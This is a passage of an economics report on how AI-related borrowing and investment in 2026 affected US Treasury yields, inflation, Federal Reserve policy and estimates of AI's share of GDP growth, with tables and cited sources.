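| Hyperscaler bonds and convertibles sold in 2026 | $309 billion | 1.0% | 2 to 3 basis points |
| AI-related debt in 2026, Federal Reserve count | $680 billion | 2.3% | 5 to 7 |
| Expected borrowing over three years | $1.6 trillion | 5.3% | 11 to 16 |

The 30-year yield rose by 103 basis points between February and October. On these assumptions, this year's hyperscaler bonds account for almost none of that rise. If investors had already adjusted prices for three years of AI borrowing, that borrowing would account for at most about a sixth. On $2 trillion of new government debt, an extra 3 basis points costs $600 million a year, and an extra 16 costs $3.2 billion. The government already pays more than $1 trillion a year in interest.

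The estimate could be too low at the longest maturities, because the rule describes government debt of all lengths and the hyperscalers prefer long bonds.

### Why 30-year bonds matter more than the total

Alphabet's dollar sale on August 6 included $10 billion of bonds maturing in 20 to 40 years. The following week the Treasury auctioned $25 billion of 30-year bonds. Alphabet's long bonds were tiny compared with the whole Treasury market, but they were 40 percent of the size of that auction. Amazon's March sale included $14 billion of bonds maturing in 20 years or more. Fewer investors want bonds this long, and those who do are mainly insurers and pension funds. According to Goldman, AI companies have sold 40 percent of the year's investment-grade bonds with maturities of 15 years or more.

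Long bonds also expose their owners to more interest rate risk. If yields rise by 0.1 percentage points, a five-year Treasury loses about 0.4 percent of its value and a 30-year Treasury about 1.5 percent. An investor who buys $10 billion of 30-year bonds therefore takes on about as much risk as one who buys $34 billion of five-year notes. This is the best argument for Bessent's advice, because if Alphabet had raised the same $10 billion for five years, investors would have had to absorb less than a third as much risk.

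Hedge funds could make a sell-off worse. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Patterson and Mallaby that funds using borrowed money for one kind of trade hold almost 10 percent of Treasuries. He worries about financial stability if those trades unravel in a volatile market. (He did not blame AI borrowing for the rise in Treasury yields.)

Expected rate increases, however, explain the rise in yields better than a glut of long bonds does. If the glut were the main cause, 30-year yields should have risen more than others. But from August 18 to late September, the 30-year yield rose only from 5.34 to 5.44 percent, while the 10-year yield rose from 4.72 to 5.14 percent. The late September figures come from an interview with Gundlach that 张 reported in *新债王*. Two-year yields, which depend mostly on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, rose from about 4.2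 percent in early August to 4.9 percent. The buybacks may also have held the 30-year yield down a little.

In September, Bessent defended the bond market by saying that investors "are not demanding a premium for longer-term U.S. debt". An excess of long bonds would normally create such a premium, so his statement, if correct, also weakens his August complaint.

The government may shift to shorter-term borrowing, as Bessent advised the companies to do, before they do. For several quarters the Treasury had promised to keep its auction sizes unchanged for "at least the next several quarters", but in November it dropped "at least". 财联社 reports that analysts expect more debt of two to seven years and perhaps smaller auctions of 20- and 30-year bonds, starting in 2027. JPMorgan's strategists expect the Treasury to keep the long auctions unchanged and let their share shrink as it sells more short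 debt.

### The case against the deficit

Mallaby agrees that AI bonds compete with Treasuries, but he thinks the government is the main cause of its own problem, because its deficit stimulates the economy, adds to inflation and forces it to sell huge amounts of bonds. He says Bessent has the story "back to front" and that government borrowing is raising costs for AI companies, which is the usual direction of crowding out. He also finds it odd that an administration that wants to win the AI race with China objects to how companies pay for it.

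The investor Stanley Druckenmiller, Bessent's mentor, made a related criticism of the buybacks in the Wall Street Journal. "You can't buy your way out of a solvency conversation with liquidity tools," he wrote, as quoted by The National (2026). Buybacks can help investors who have trouble selling a bond, but they do nothing to reassure those who doubt the government will get its debt under control. Bessent answered that US bonds had been flat since President Trump took office.

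The two kinds of crowding out can happen at once, because the government and the companies draw on the same savings. The government borrows several times as much as the companies, so it probably raises their borrowing costs more than they raise the government's.

The deficit was already very large in 2025, so it explains why yields are high better than why they rose in 2026. Investors may instead have been reacting to the outlook for government borrowing. Fortune (2026) cites a warning from the Treasury's advisers that current auction sizes would leave the government $1.45 trillion short in fiscal 2027 and 2028. The government will have to borrow more to fill that gap, and Gundlach expects AI companies to sell large amounts of debt at the same time.

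By contrast, BNP Paribas Asset Management's *View from the markets* (2026) attributes the August sell-off more to company bond sales and the extra yield investors want for holding long bonds than to worries about government debt or inflation.

### Oil and the war with Iran

Many investors mainly blame oil for the summer's rise in long-term rates. The fund manager CPRAM calls the oil shock the main reason and AI debt the newest one. The United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement on June 17, and Trump declared it over on July 8. Brent crude, the international benchmark, then rose from around $70 a barrel to $100 before easing to about $90. Expensive oil raises inflation, and investors want higher yields when they expect inflation to erode their interest payments or the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

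The dates fit fairly well. US yields reached a low on June 29, when oil was cheap, and climbed through July and August. But Brent crude had been much higher in the spring, when it peaked near $126, according to the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* (2026). Since the 30-year yield was higher in August than at any time in the spring, something besides the oil price must have changed. One possible cause is that in June the Federal Reserve stopped signaling that it was likely to cut rates.

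Bessent himself has since put more weight on energy than on company bonds. In September he said that bond yields had "never been more correlated to the energy price". In late October he blamed energy again, along with the Federal Reserve's rate cut before the 2024 election, and said that AI financing was not a problem at all, according to 董, in *贝森特“安抚华尔街*. (That last remark was about the risk of companies failing to repay, not about competition with Treasuries.)

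The November edition of the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* also lists several causes: stronger economic activity "and associated financing needs", disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase.

### Do yields rise when AI companies borrow?

Treasury yields did not move with AI bond sales in the fall, as they should have if each wave of sales pushed yields up. The hyperscalers sold almost no dollar bonds in September and most of October, yet the 30-year yield rose from about 5.24 percent after Bessent's interview to its peak of 5.66 percent on October 5. Between October 30 and November 6, in the middle of the companies' $67 billion of sales, the yield fell from 5.31 to 5.26 percent. The next week, when they seem to have sold little or nothing, it rose by 22 basis points, the largest weekly rise since April 2025.

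This is evidence against a large immediate effect, though the fall in technology shares on November 5 may have led some investors to buy Treasuries, hiding a small effect. Bond prices also depend on what investors expect. Investors knew in September that more AI bonds were coming, so a fund could have sold its Treasuries weeks before the companies issued them.

Yields also rose in other countries. In *Bessent and the Bonds*, the economist Krugman (2026) cites figures from the European think tank Bruegel showing that thirty-year yields in the United States, Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Japan rose by between 45 and 79 basis points in the six months to August 28. The US increase of 58 was in the middle. Most hyperscaler bonds are in dollars, so if competition from them mainly hurt the US government, its yields should have risen more than other countries'. Krugman concludes that policy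 in Washington is not the main cause. He still thinks AI is the simplest explanation, because a boom on this scale can raise interest rates everywhere.

### The neutral interest rate

Krugman's argument is about all the money that companies want to invest, whether or not they raise it by selling bonds. An interest rate balances saving against investment. Suppose that at a rate of 2 percent after inflation, people want to save $100, and companies, home buyers and governments want to use $100. AI companies then add $5 of new projects. Demand at 2 percent is now $105, but savings are still $100, so the rate rises. At 2.5 percent, people might save $102, and some of the other borrowers might drop their plans, so the savings would fund $97 of other projects and $5 of AI projects.

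The neutral interest rate, or r-star, is the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If AI raises r-star, the Federal Reserve has to set higher rates to keep the economy steady, and long-term Treasury yields rise too. Citi economist Johanna Chua said in October that central banks were coming to see AI's demand for capital as pushing up r-star, 董 reports.

Bond sales are a poor measure of this pressure, because a data center that Alphabet pays for in cash also uses up savings. Alphabet could have put that cash into Treasuries, or paid it to shareholders who would have invested some of it. The five hyperscalers are expected to make $361 billion more in capital expenditure in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to 1.2 percent of US GDP. Some of their suppliers and customers are also investing more. Slok expects data center construction to grow from about 1 percent of GDP to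 about 3 percent at its peak.

The rise in real yields, which are yields after inflation, supports the argument. According to CaixaBank Research's *We need to talk about interest rates*, real yields account for most of the recent increase in both 10- and 30-year yields. Long-term US real yields are between 2.5 and 3 percent, while investors expect medium-term inflation of just over 2 percent. If investors had simply expected oil to cause years of high inflation, expected inflation would account for more of the increase. But large deficits and an approaching central bank rate increase also raise real yields, so these figures cannot show that AI borrowing is the cause.

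Krugman compares 2026 with the late 1990s, when companies were investing heavily in computers and the internet. Long-term interest rates were higher then than in 2026, but inflation was low and the government had a budget surplus, so neither inflation nor a deficit can explain those rates.

The neutral rate is also a problem for Bessent's prediction that rates will fall once AI makes the economy more productive. He thinks productivity could grow by 2.5 or 3 percent a year. That might well reduce inflation, but it would also make new investments more profitable, so companies would want to borrow more. Real rates could stay high even as inflation fell. A finance chief who expects real rates to stay high has less reason to choose five-year bonds.

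If AI has raised the neutral rate, shorter-term company bonds and Treasury buybacks would shift some pressure away from 30-year yields but would not reduce the demand for savings. Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, expects real yields to keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them", according to Euronext. Ashok Bhatia, chief investment officer at the fund manager Neuberger, estimates that real yields of 3 to 4 percent would start to hurt economic growth.

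## Christopher Wood's warning that AI spending adds to inflation

Heavy AI spending may raise consumer prices as well as interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, US consumer prices rose an estimated 3.8 percent in the year to August, nearly twice the central bank's 2 percent target.

According to the Free Press Journal, Wood argues that data centers use up chips, electricity, materials and labor now, while any gain in productivity comes later. Suppose the world's factories can make 100 memory chips a month, and laptop makers buy 80 of them and data centers 20. Data centers then want 50. A new chip factory takes years to build, so the price of chips rises until laptop makers settle for 50, and laptops cost more. AI may eventually help other companies make things more cheaply, but shoppers pay the higher laptop price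 in the meantime.

A data center needs the same chips and electricians whether Amazon pays with a bond or with its own cash. Yet news reports often combine Wood's warning about AI spending with a second claim, that the borrowing itself is inflationary. The Free Press Journal, for example, writes that the surge in corporate borrowing has raised concerns about inflation.

### Does it matter that bonds pay for the data centers?

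A bond sale moves existing savings from a lender to a spender. If a pension fund buys $100 million of Amazon bonds, Amazon can spend $100 million more on data centers, and the fund has $100 million less to lend to others. If the fund would otherwise have bought bonds from a company that was building a factory, the data centers replace the factory and total demand hardly changes. If the fund would have left the money in a bank account, total demand rises by up to $100 million. A bank loan is more likely to add to demand, because the bank creates a new deposit when it lends, without drawing on anyone's savings.

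The same question applies to a company's own cash. Alphabet adds to demand if it builds with cash it would otherwise have left in the bank. If it funds the building by cutting share buybacks, its shareholders have less to spend or invest. Greg Jensen of the investment firm Bridgewater wrote in *Understanding AI’s More Dangerous Phase* early in 2026 that the largest technology companies had sharply cut buybacks, and that their investment was growing fast enough to constrain other spending.

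Bonds do matter for inflation when they let a company build more than it otherwise could. Amazon's operating cash flow did not cover its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, so without lenders it would have had to build less, sell shares or draw down its cash. But the $223 billion of bond sales greatly overstates this effect. Alphabet added to its cash in the same six months, and unspent money doesn't raise prices.

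There is some evidence that AI spending has displaced other investment. Knightley (2026) found in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to the first quarter of 2026. The bonds probably did not cause most of that fall, because it began in late 2024 and the hyperscalers did not borrow heavily until late 2025. By October 2026, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh saw investment growth broadening beyond high technology (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). If other companies are no longer cutting back, AI spending adds more to total demand than it did in 2025.

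Wood's worry about inflation also partly conflicts with his worry that AI companies compete with other borrowers. The more AI companies' bonds crowd out other borrowers, the less those borrowers spend, and the less the buildout adds to inflation. Both effects can occur, but not at full strength at the same time.

### Memory chips and software

The Federal Reserve sets its inflation target using the price index for personal consumption expenditures, or PCE. Core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.4 percent in August. The better-known consumer price index, or CPI, gives different weights to many of the same goods, so AI can affect the two indexes differently.

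The effect is clearest in the price of memory chips. In July an 8-gigabyte memory module cost about $148, up from $35 a year earlier, 董 reports. O'Trakoun (2026) points out in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that the effect is easiest to see in the prices producers charge each other, because businesses do most AI investment. But the effect has also reached households. In June Apple raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads by $100 to $300, blaming component costs, and Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150, according to 董.

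The CPI for computer software and accessories rose by a record 17 percent in the year to June (Hoenig (2026), in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns*). Goldman Sachs expected the equivalent PCE increase to peak at about 30 percent in November. The category makes up only a little over 1 percent of household spending in the PCE index, but a rise that large still has a noticeable effect:

1.2 percent (weight) × 30 percent (price rise) = 0.36 percentage points of inflation

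Some of that increase may be an error. A Federal Reserve paper co-written by Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, examined a period from November to March when core goods prices rose at an annual rate of 5.5 percent. Software and accessories accounted for 2.8 percentage points of that, but the paper identified possible measurement errors in the figures, according to Dolan, in *AI frenzy stokes inflation heat too*. Such an error could arise because the category combines memory sticks with software. If statisticians rely too much on the price of memory sticks, they will record a jump in software prices that did not happen.

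Comparisons with other countries also suggest that the US figures are too high. Memory chips trade on a world market, yet Goldman's July forecast put their peak effect on inflation at 36 basis points in the United States and 1 to 9 in other rich economies, 董 reports. The main reason for the difference is the category's unusually high weight in the PCE index. That weight is also one reason that core PCE inflation, which is normally lower than core CPI inflation, has run above it. PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories* puts the change in the gap between the two measures at almost one percentage point and attributes it largely to AI.

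The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the PCE index, changed its method at the end of September. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the new method would lower August's core inflation rate from 3.4 to 3.2 percent. This 0.2-point reduction is about the size of the suspected error in software, but Goldman was still reporting the error in October, so the new method may have corrected something else.

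### Household electricity

US households paid an average of 19 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in May 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data. That was about 27 percent more than four years earlier, or about 6 percent a year. Electricity makes up roughly 2.5 percent of the CPI, so rising electricity prices, from all causes, add about 0.15 percentage points a year to inflation.

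Goldman attributes 5 to 10 basis points of core PCE inflation to data centers' demand for electricity. Core inflation excludes household power bills, but it rises when companies pass their own power costs on to customers. Data centers use only about 6 percent of the country's electricity, but a modest increase in demand can raise prices sharply where a grid has little spare capacity. Price increases are much larger in some states served by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States.

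Electricity prices could keep adding to inflation after memory prices settle. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimates that data centers will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to PCE inflation in 2030, even if the boom is modest.

### Construction costs and wages

Data center construction can raise consumer prices indirectly, even though households do not buy data centers, if developers bid up metal prices and wages that other companies also pay. Goldman estimates that higher industrial metal prices add about 5 basis points to core inflation. But it found no similar pressure from construction workers' pay in the states with the most data center building, according to 董.

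Weak demand from other builders may explain this. Knightley finds that construction spending is growing only for data centers and power generation. High mortgage rates have held back home building, so data center developers can hire workers who might otherwise be building houses.

Wages in the wider economy aren't accelerating either. Private employers' labor costs rose 3.3 percent in the year to June, and average hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent in the year to August. Both increases were smaller than a year earlier.

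### Import prices

董 reports that import prices were 5.95 percent higher than a year earlier when bond manager Jeffrey Gundlach discussed them in September. The official index excludes import duties, so tariffs do not directly explain the rise. Oil prices, chip prices and a weaker dollar probably all contributed. Knightley says technology imports have tripled in value in two years to $60 billion a month, partly because chip prices surged.

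Gundlach did not estimate AI's share of the increase. He averaged import and export prices to argue that true inflation was around 7 percent, but that average is a poor guide to what households pay because both indexes include large amounts of oil and industrial equipment. Most of the servers that hyperscalers import go into data centers and are not sold to households. Importing them limits inflation in one respect, because building a server in Taiwan does not use American factory workers.

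### How much AI adds in total

Goldman's October estimate adds up the main channels. The figure for electronics is a forecast for the following year.

| Channel | Effect on core PCE inflation |
|---|---|
| Software and accessories | About 20 basis points, mostly measurement error |
| Computers and other electronics | About 15 |
| Electricity | 5 to 10 |
| Industrial metals | About 5 |
| Construction wages | None found |
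| Total | About 45 |

董 reports that about half of the total is a real increase in costs and the rest is measurement error. Core inflation in August was 1.4 percentage points above the 2 percent target. AI accounts for about a third of that excess in the published figures, but about a sixth without the measurement error. For a household that spends $80,000 a year, the real increase is roughly $180.

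The Canadian bank CIBC reached a similar figure using a different method. Its *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation* estimates that AI will add about 0.4 percentage points to total inflation in 2026. It also estimates that the economy is producing more than it can without strain, and that it would be below that level if not for AI.

Goldman expects AI's contribution to inflation to peak at about 50 basis points at the end of 2026 and fall to 10 by the end of 2027. That contribution can shrink without prices falling. If the $148 memory module still costs $148 a year later, it adds nothing to that year's inflation, even though buyers still pay four times the old price. For AI to keep adding to inflation, demand has to keep growing faster than supply. Goldman also expects the hyperscalers to spend about 50 percent more in 2027 than in 2026, so its inflation forecast depends on chip makers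 and power companies expanding quickly enough to meet that demand.

The forecast could also be too low because it covers only certain goods and services. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, worries that AI is overheating the whole economy. He told reporters on November 19 that the investment boom was indirectly raising the prices of services, and called inflation "borderline disturbingly high", according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026).

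One way this could happen is through the stock market. Knightley estimates that gains in share prices since ChatGPT's release have led households to spend an extra $144 billion a year. If restaurants and hotels are already busy, more customers will push up their prices. But services depend heavily on labor, so an overheating economy would normally make wages rise faster, and wage growth had not picked up by August.

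### Oil, tariffs and the budget deficit

In September, Federal Reserve staff attributed the rise in inflation from a year earlier to AI, past tariff increases, and higher energy and materials costs caused by the conflict in the Middle East. They did not say how much each contributed.

- **Oil:** total PCE inflation was 0.4 percentage points above core inflation in August, mostly because of energy. Expensive fuel also raises core inflation, since airlines, delivery companies and manufacturers pass on the cost. Oil therefore probably added more to total inflation in 2026 than AI did.
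- **Tariffs:** their effect on goods prices is fading while AI's is growing, according to the Washington Post's reading of the September minutes, which 董 reports. A tariff raises a price once, so it stops adding to annual inflation after about a year unless the government raises it again.
- **The deficit:** at 6 to 7 percent of GDP, it is several times larger than this year's increase in hyperscaler spending, which equals about 1.2 percent. As with bond yields, though, it explains why inflation is high better than why it rose in 2026.

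According to Warsh, inflation had been above the 2 percent target for nearly six years by October 2026. So it rose above the target well before the AI boom, and would probably still be above it without the boom.

### The case that AI will lower prices

Warsh wrote in November 2025, before he became chairman, that AI would be a major force for lower inflation because it would raise productivity. If wages rise 3.1 percent in a year and each worker produces 2.5 percent more, the labor cost of each product rises by only about 0.6 percent, so companies can raise pay without raising prices much.

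Wood agrees that AI could eventually reduce costs. He adds that it could reduce demand for workers and weaken wages. 5paisa reports that labor's share of US output has already fallen to a record low. Lower wages would reduce companies' costs and leave households with less to spend, both of which would tend to hold prices down.

Evidence that AI has weakened the job market is limited so far. Knightley cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, in which employers gave AI as a reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 percent of the total. But the firm warns that employers may cite AI to please investors. Unemployment also fell to 4.1 percent in July and August, lower than in late 2025.

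Weak wages do not guarantee low inflation, because companies can keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices. In the year to August, average hourly earnings rose less than prices, so workers lost purchasing power while inflation stayed high.

Most of the disagreement is about timing. According to MacroMicro, the economist Ed Yardeni accepts Warsh's argument for the long term but thinks AI is raising inflation now. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that AI was pushing up demand and inflation, and that productivity gains might lower them only "in the future" (Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He gave no date. Goldman expects AI to lower inflation in the long run, but by less than the internet did in the 1990s.

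### What the Federal Reserve has done

The Federal Reserve fights inflation by raising its policy rate, which makes loans more expensive and discourages spending. Central banks often ignore a price shock they expect to pass, such as one from a one-time tariff. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, argued in July that AI was different if it led to a sustained rise in demand relative to supply. Capital Brief's *AI boom adding to inflation pressure* reports that AI was his main inflation concern.

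| Meeting in 2026 | Policy rate | Discussion of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 16–17 | Held at 3.50–3.75 percent | Officials listed AI investment with tariffs and the Middle East war as forces that could keep inflation high |
| September 15–16 | Raised to 3.75–4.00 percent | Staff blamed AI for part of the rise in consumer goods prices |
| October 27–28 | Held at 3.75–4.00 percent | Many officials said AI demand was straining supply and raising prices |

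The September increase was the first in three years. In October two of the twelve voting members, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, wanted another quarter-point increase (Rugaber (2026), in *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*). Warsh said most of his colleagues did not think the economy was "running too hot", partly because he believes productivity is growing (Rainey (2026), in *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*).

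The October minutes showed more concern about inflation than his remarks had suggested. Almost all officials thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate, and several said price pressure was spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction", Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*. By November 18, traders saw about a 96 percent chance of a quarter-point increase at the December 8–9 meeting, and otherwise expected a half-point increase. Officials do not expect inflation to return to 2 percent until 2029.

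Higher rates may do little to slow the largest AI companies. If a quarter-point increase had applied to all $309 billion of bonds and convertible notes that the hyperscalers sold in 2026, it would have cost them this much:

$309 billion × 0.25 percent = about $770 million a year

That is 0.1 percent of their expected capital expenditure for the year. Paul Donovan of UBS said AI demand was "largely beyond the Fed's reach", and that the central bank could offset it only by causing near-recession conditions in the parts of the economy that respond to interest rates. Those include small businesses and households with mortgages, car loans and credit card debt.

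Donovan's argument is weaker for data center developers and companies such as Oracle, which depend more on borrowing. Higher rates could also lower share prices, which would make it more expensive to raise money from shareholders and reduce the extra spending that stock market gains have encouraged. Local governments may restrain the buildout more directly, since voters in 44 places approved restrictions on data centers in November.

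In a note on November 5, Wood argued that a slowdown in AI spending could weaken US growth and lead investors to expect lower interest rates, according to EconoTimes' *Gold Could Gain if AI Spending Slows, Jefferies Strategist Says* (2026).

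## AI investment as nearly half of US economic growth

Wood's warning about growth depends on how much of that growth comes from AI spending. In September he put AI investment at nearly 48 percent of real (inflation-adjusted) GDP growth over the four quarters to mid-2026. By November his estimate was about two-thirds. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March, put the share at 75 percent for the first quarter of 2026. He wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Economists who subtract imported equipment get about a third.

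### How to calculate a contribution to growth

A category of spending contributes to GDP growth according to its size and how fast it grows. EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from a Washington think tank, gives the example of data center construction. It grew by about 40 percent in a year but made up only 0.1 percent of GDP:

0.1 percent (share of GDP) × 40 percent (growth) = 0.04 percentage points

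Computers matter more. In late 2025 US companies were investing in them at a rate of $325 billion a year, about 1 percent of GDP, and in the next quarter they invested 18 percent more. The United States reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which means multiplying by roughly four:

1 percent × 18 percent × 4 = 0.72 percentage points

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) put AI investment's actual contribution to US economic growth at 0.59 percentage points. Their estimate is lower mainly because real growth excludes price increases, and computer parts were getting more expensive.

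The shares of GDP growth credited to different parts of the economy can add up to more than 100 percent, because other parts subtract from growth. In the first official estimate for early 2026, GDP grew 2.0 percent. Consumer spending contributed 1.08 percentage points and business investment 1.48, or 54 and 74 percent of the total. Trade subtracted 1.3 points and housing 0.31, according to the think tank CEPR. So even if AI accounted for 75 percent of growth, as Sacks says, other parts of the economy may have contributed much more than the remaining 25 percent.

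Shares of growth mean even less when growth is weak. In the last quarter of 2025, the economy grew only 0.2 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. AI-related investment contributed 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports, or 375 percent of that growth.

### Why imports have to come out

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up spending by households, businesses and governments, add exports, and subtract imports because other countries made them. If Amazon buys a $100 server from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP does not change. An economist who counts only the investment will overstate AI's contribution to US GDP by $100.

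Most of the equipment in a data center comes from abroad. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman assumes that imports supply about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction, or 75 percent overall. AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

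The data published with *The AI Buildout and the Economy* show how much difference this makes. The figures are percentage points of annualized growth.

| Quarter | AI-related investment | Net imports of computers and parts | Contribution after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.99 | -0.49 | 0.50 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.02 | -0.01 | 1.01 |
| July–September 2025 | 0.43 | -0.01 | 0.42 |
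| October–December 2025 | 0.75 | -0.61 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.18 | -0.45 | 0.73 |

According to later figures, the economy grew 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so AI's share of that growth was 56 percent before subtracting imports and 35 percent after. Sacks's figure of 75 percent does not subtract imports and includes all kinds of research and development.

Software supplied 0.53 of the 0.73 points in that quarter. Computers, data center buildings and power facilities supplied 0.20 points after subtracting imports, or about a tenth of growth. Their average over the four quarters to March was similar. The hyperscalers sell bonds mainly to help pay for this equipment and construction, so the part of US growth that depends on their borrowing is much smaller than the headline shares.

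These estimates are rough because the national accounts have no category for AI. Soto and colleagues overstate the contribution by including all software and all power facilities, but understate it by leaving out networking equipment. The trade data do not separate servers from household laptops, so the researchers use a rule of thumb to reduce the import figure.

### ING's three answers and Wood's 48 percent

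In August, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated technology's share of growth in three ways. The second column compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025.

| What counts | Share of growth, second quarter of 2026 | Average over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centers | 50.2% | 46.6% |
| Computers, related equipment and software | 44% | 43.3% |
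| Computers, software and data centers, minus net imports | 36% | 37% |

The broadest definition includes photocopiers and medical instruments. For the narrowest definition, Knightley adjusted the value of imports for the steep rise in chip prices to avoid subtracting too much. He then rounded the result down to about a third because companies also buy computers and software unrelated to AI.

Wood's 48 percent is between the two figures in the top row and well above the 36 or 37 percent left after subtracting imports. He therefore probably used a broad definition and did not subtract imports, although press accounts of his note do not describe his method. Knightley's preferred method gives a share of about a third rather than nearly half.

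### Why Wood's estimate rose to two-thirds

EconoTimes reports that Wood estimated in his November 5 note that AI capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points, or about 67 percent, of the 2.1 percent growth over the four quarters to September.

Growth over the four quarters to mid-2026 had averaged about 2.3 percent, so his earlier 48 percent share equaled about 1.1 percentage points. If AI's contribution had stayed at 1.1 points, lower total growth would have raised the share only to about 53 percent. Most of the increase came from the extra 0.3 points he now credited to AI.

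Moving the window forward by one quarter could account for much of that. In the quarter that dropped out, July to September 2025, the economy grew a strong 4.4 percent, according to Fox Business' *US economic growth bounces back*, but AI investment contributed only 0.43 points even before subtracting imports. In the quarter that replaced it, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in computers and 9.6 percent in software, according to Rainey's (2026) *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

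For the swap to explain the whole increase, AI would need to have contributed about 1.6 points in the new quarter. This is plausible given another estimate. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* puts AI's contribution at about 1.3 points of roughly 2 percent cumulative growth over three quarters, apparently the first three of 2026, which is about 1.7 points a quarter at an annual rate. That is well above the Fed economists' 1.18 points for the first quarter, so Apollo probably counts imports too. New data can therefore explain Wood's higher estimate without a change of definition, though revisions to earlier quarters may also have contributed. Official statisticians have cut their estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025, which both of his estimates cover, from 0.5 to 0.2 percent.

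Wood's November figure is already out of date. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. On November 25 the bureau raised the third-quarter figure to 4.3 percent (Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), which lifts growth over Wood's four quarters to about 2.3 percent. His estimate of AI investment's share of growth falls to 60 percent if none of the extra growth came from AI investment, and rises to 70 percent if all of it did. The bureau also raised its growth figure for purchases by US households and private businesses, which include AI investment, by 0.9 points to 5.8 percent (Chinn (2026), *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*). Forecasts put fourth-quarter GDP growth at about 2.9 percent.

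Consumer spending also grew strongly that summer, by 3.8 percent in the advance estimate. Because it makes up about 68 percent of GDP, it contributed around 2.6 of the 3.4 percentage points of growth, or about three-quarters. The same arithmetic attributes two-thirds of growth over a year to AI.

### Other estimates

Some economists also count the wealth effect, the extra household spending that comes from rising share prices. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated in February that AI investment supplied nearly a fifth of growth in the year to the end of 2025, and about a third with the wealth effect included (Edwards, 2026, *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks*). Oxford Economics also estimated a third with the wealth effect, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026).

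| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | AI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | No | 75% |
| Wood, November | Four quarters to September 2026 | Probably not | 67% |
| Apollo | Three quarters, apparently to September 2026 | Probably not | 65% |
| Wood, September | Four quarters to mid-2026 | Probably not | 48% |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Yes | About a third |
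| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
| Oxford Economics, with wealth effect | Published August 2026 | Not stated | About a third |
| Pantheon, investment only | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Not stated | Nearly a fifth |

### What growth would have been without AI

Even a correct share does not measure how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. Furman's estimate that technology investment supplied 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 is the best-known figure in this debate. But he warned at the time that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster (Fortune, 2025). He thought this faster growth might have made up for roughly half of the growth lost from AI.

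In November 2026 he tested the idea with the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy, comparing actual spending on data centers and their equipment with its earlier trend. By the third quarter the excess had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. In the model, the buildout had raised GDP by only 0.3 percent since mid-2024, or 0.6 percent including the effect of higher stock prices. The economy grew by more than 5 percent over that period, so AI accounted for about a twentieth of the growth, or a little over a tenth with the stock gains.

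Furman's result is much lower than Knightley's partly because he leaves out software and counts only spending above the trend. His result also depends on the model's assumption that the Fed raises rates when demand is strong, which holds back housing and other investment. He calls it "just one model, not the definitive truth".

### Growth depends on the increase in spending

If a company spends $100 billion on data centers every year, that spending adds nothing to growth after the first year, because GDP includes the same $100 billion each time. AI investment can therefore stay at a record level while adding nothing to growth.

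The forecasts in *Chief Investment Officer* for the five hyperscalers follow this pattern. The last two columns show each yearly increase as a share of a $30 trillion GDP, first counting the whole increase and then only the quarter left after subtracting imports.

| Year | Capex | Change from the year before | Change as a share of GDP | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | +$175 billion | 0.58% | 0.15% |
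| 2026 | $777 billion | +$361 billion | 1.20% | 0.30% |
| 2027 | $1,080 billion | +$303 billion | 1.01% | 0.25% |
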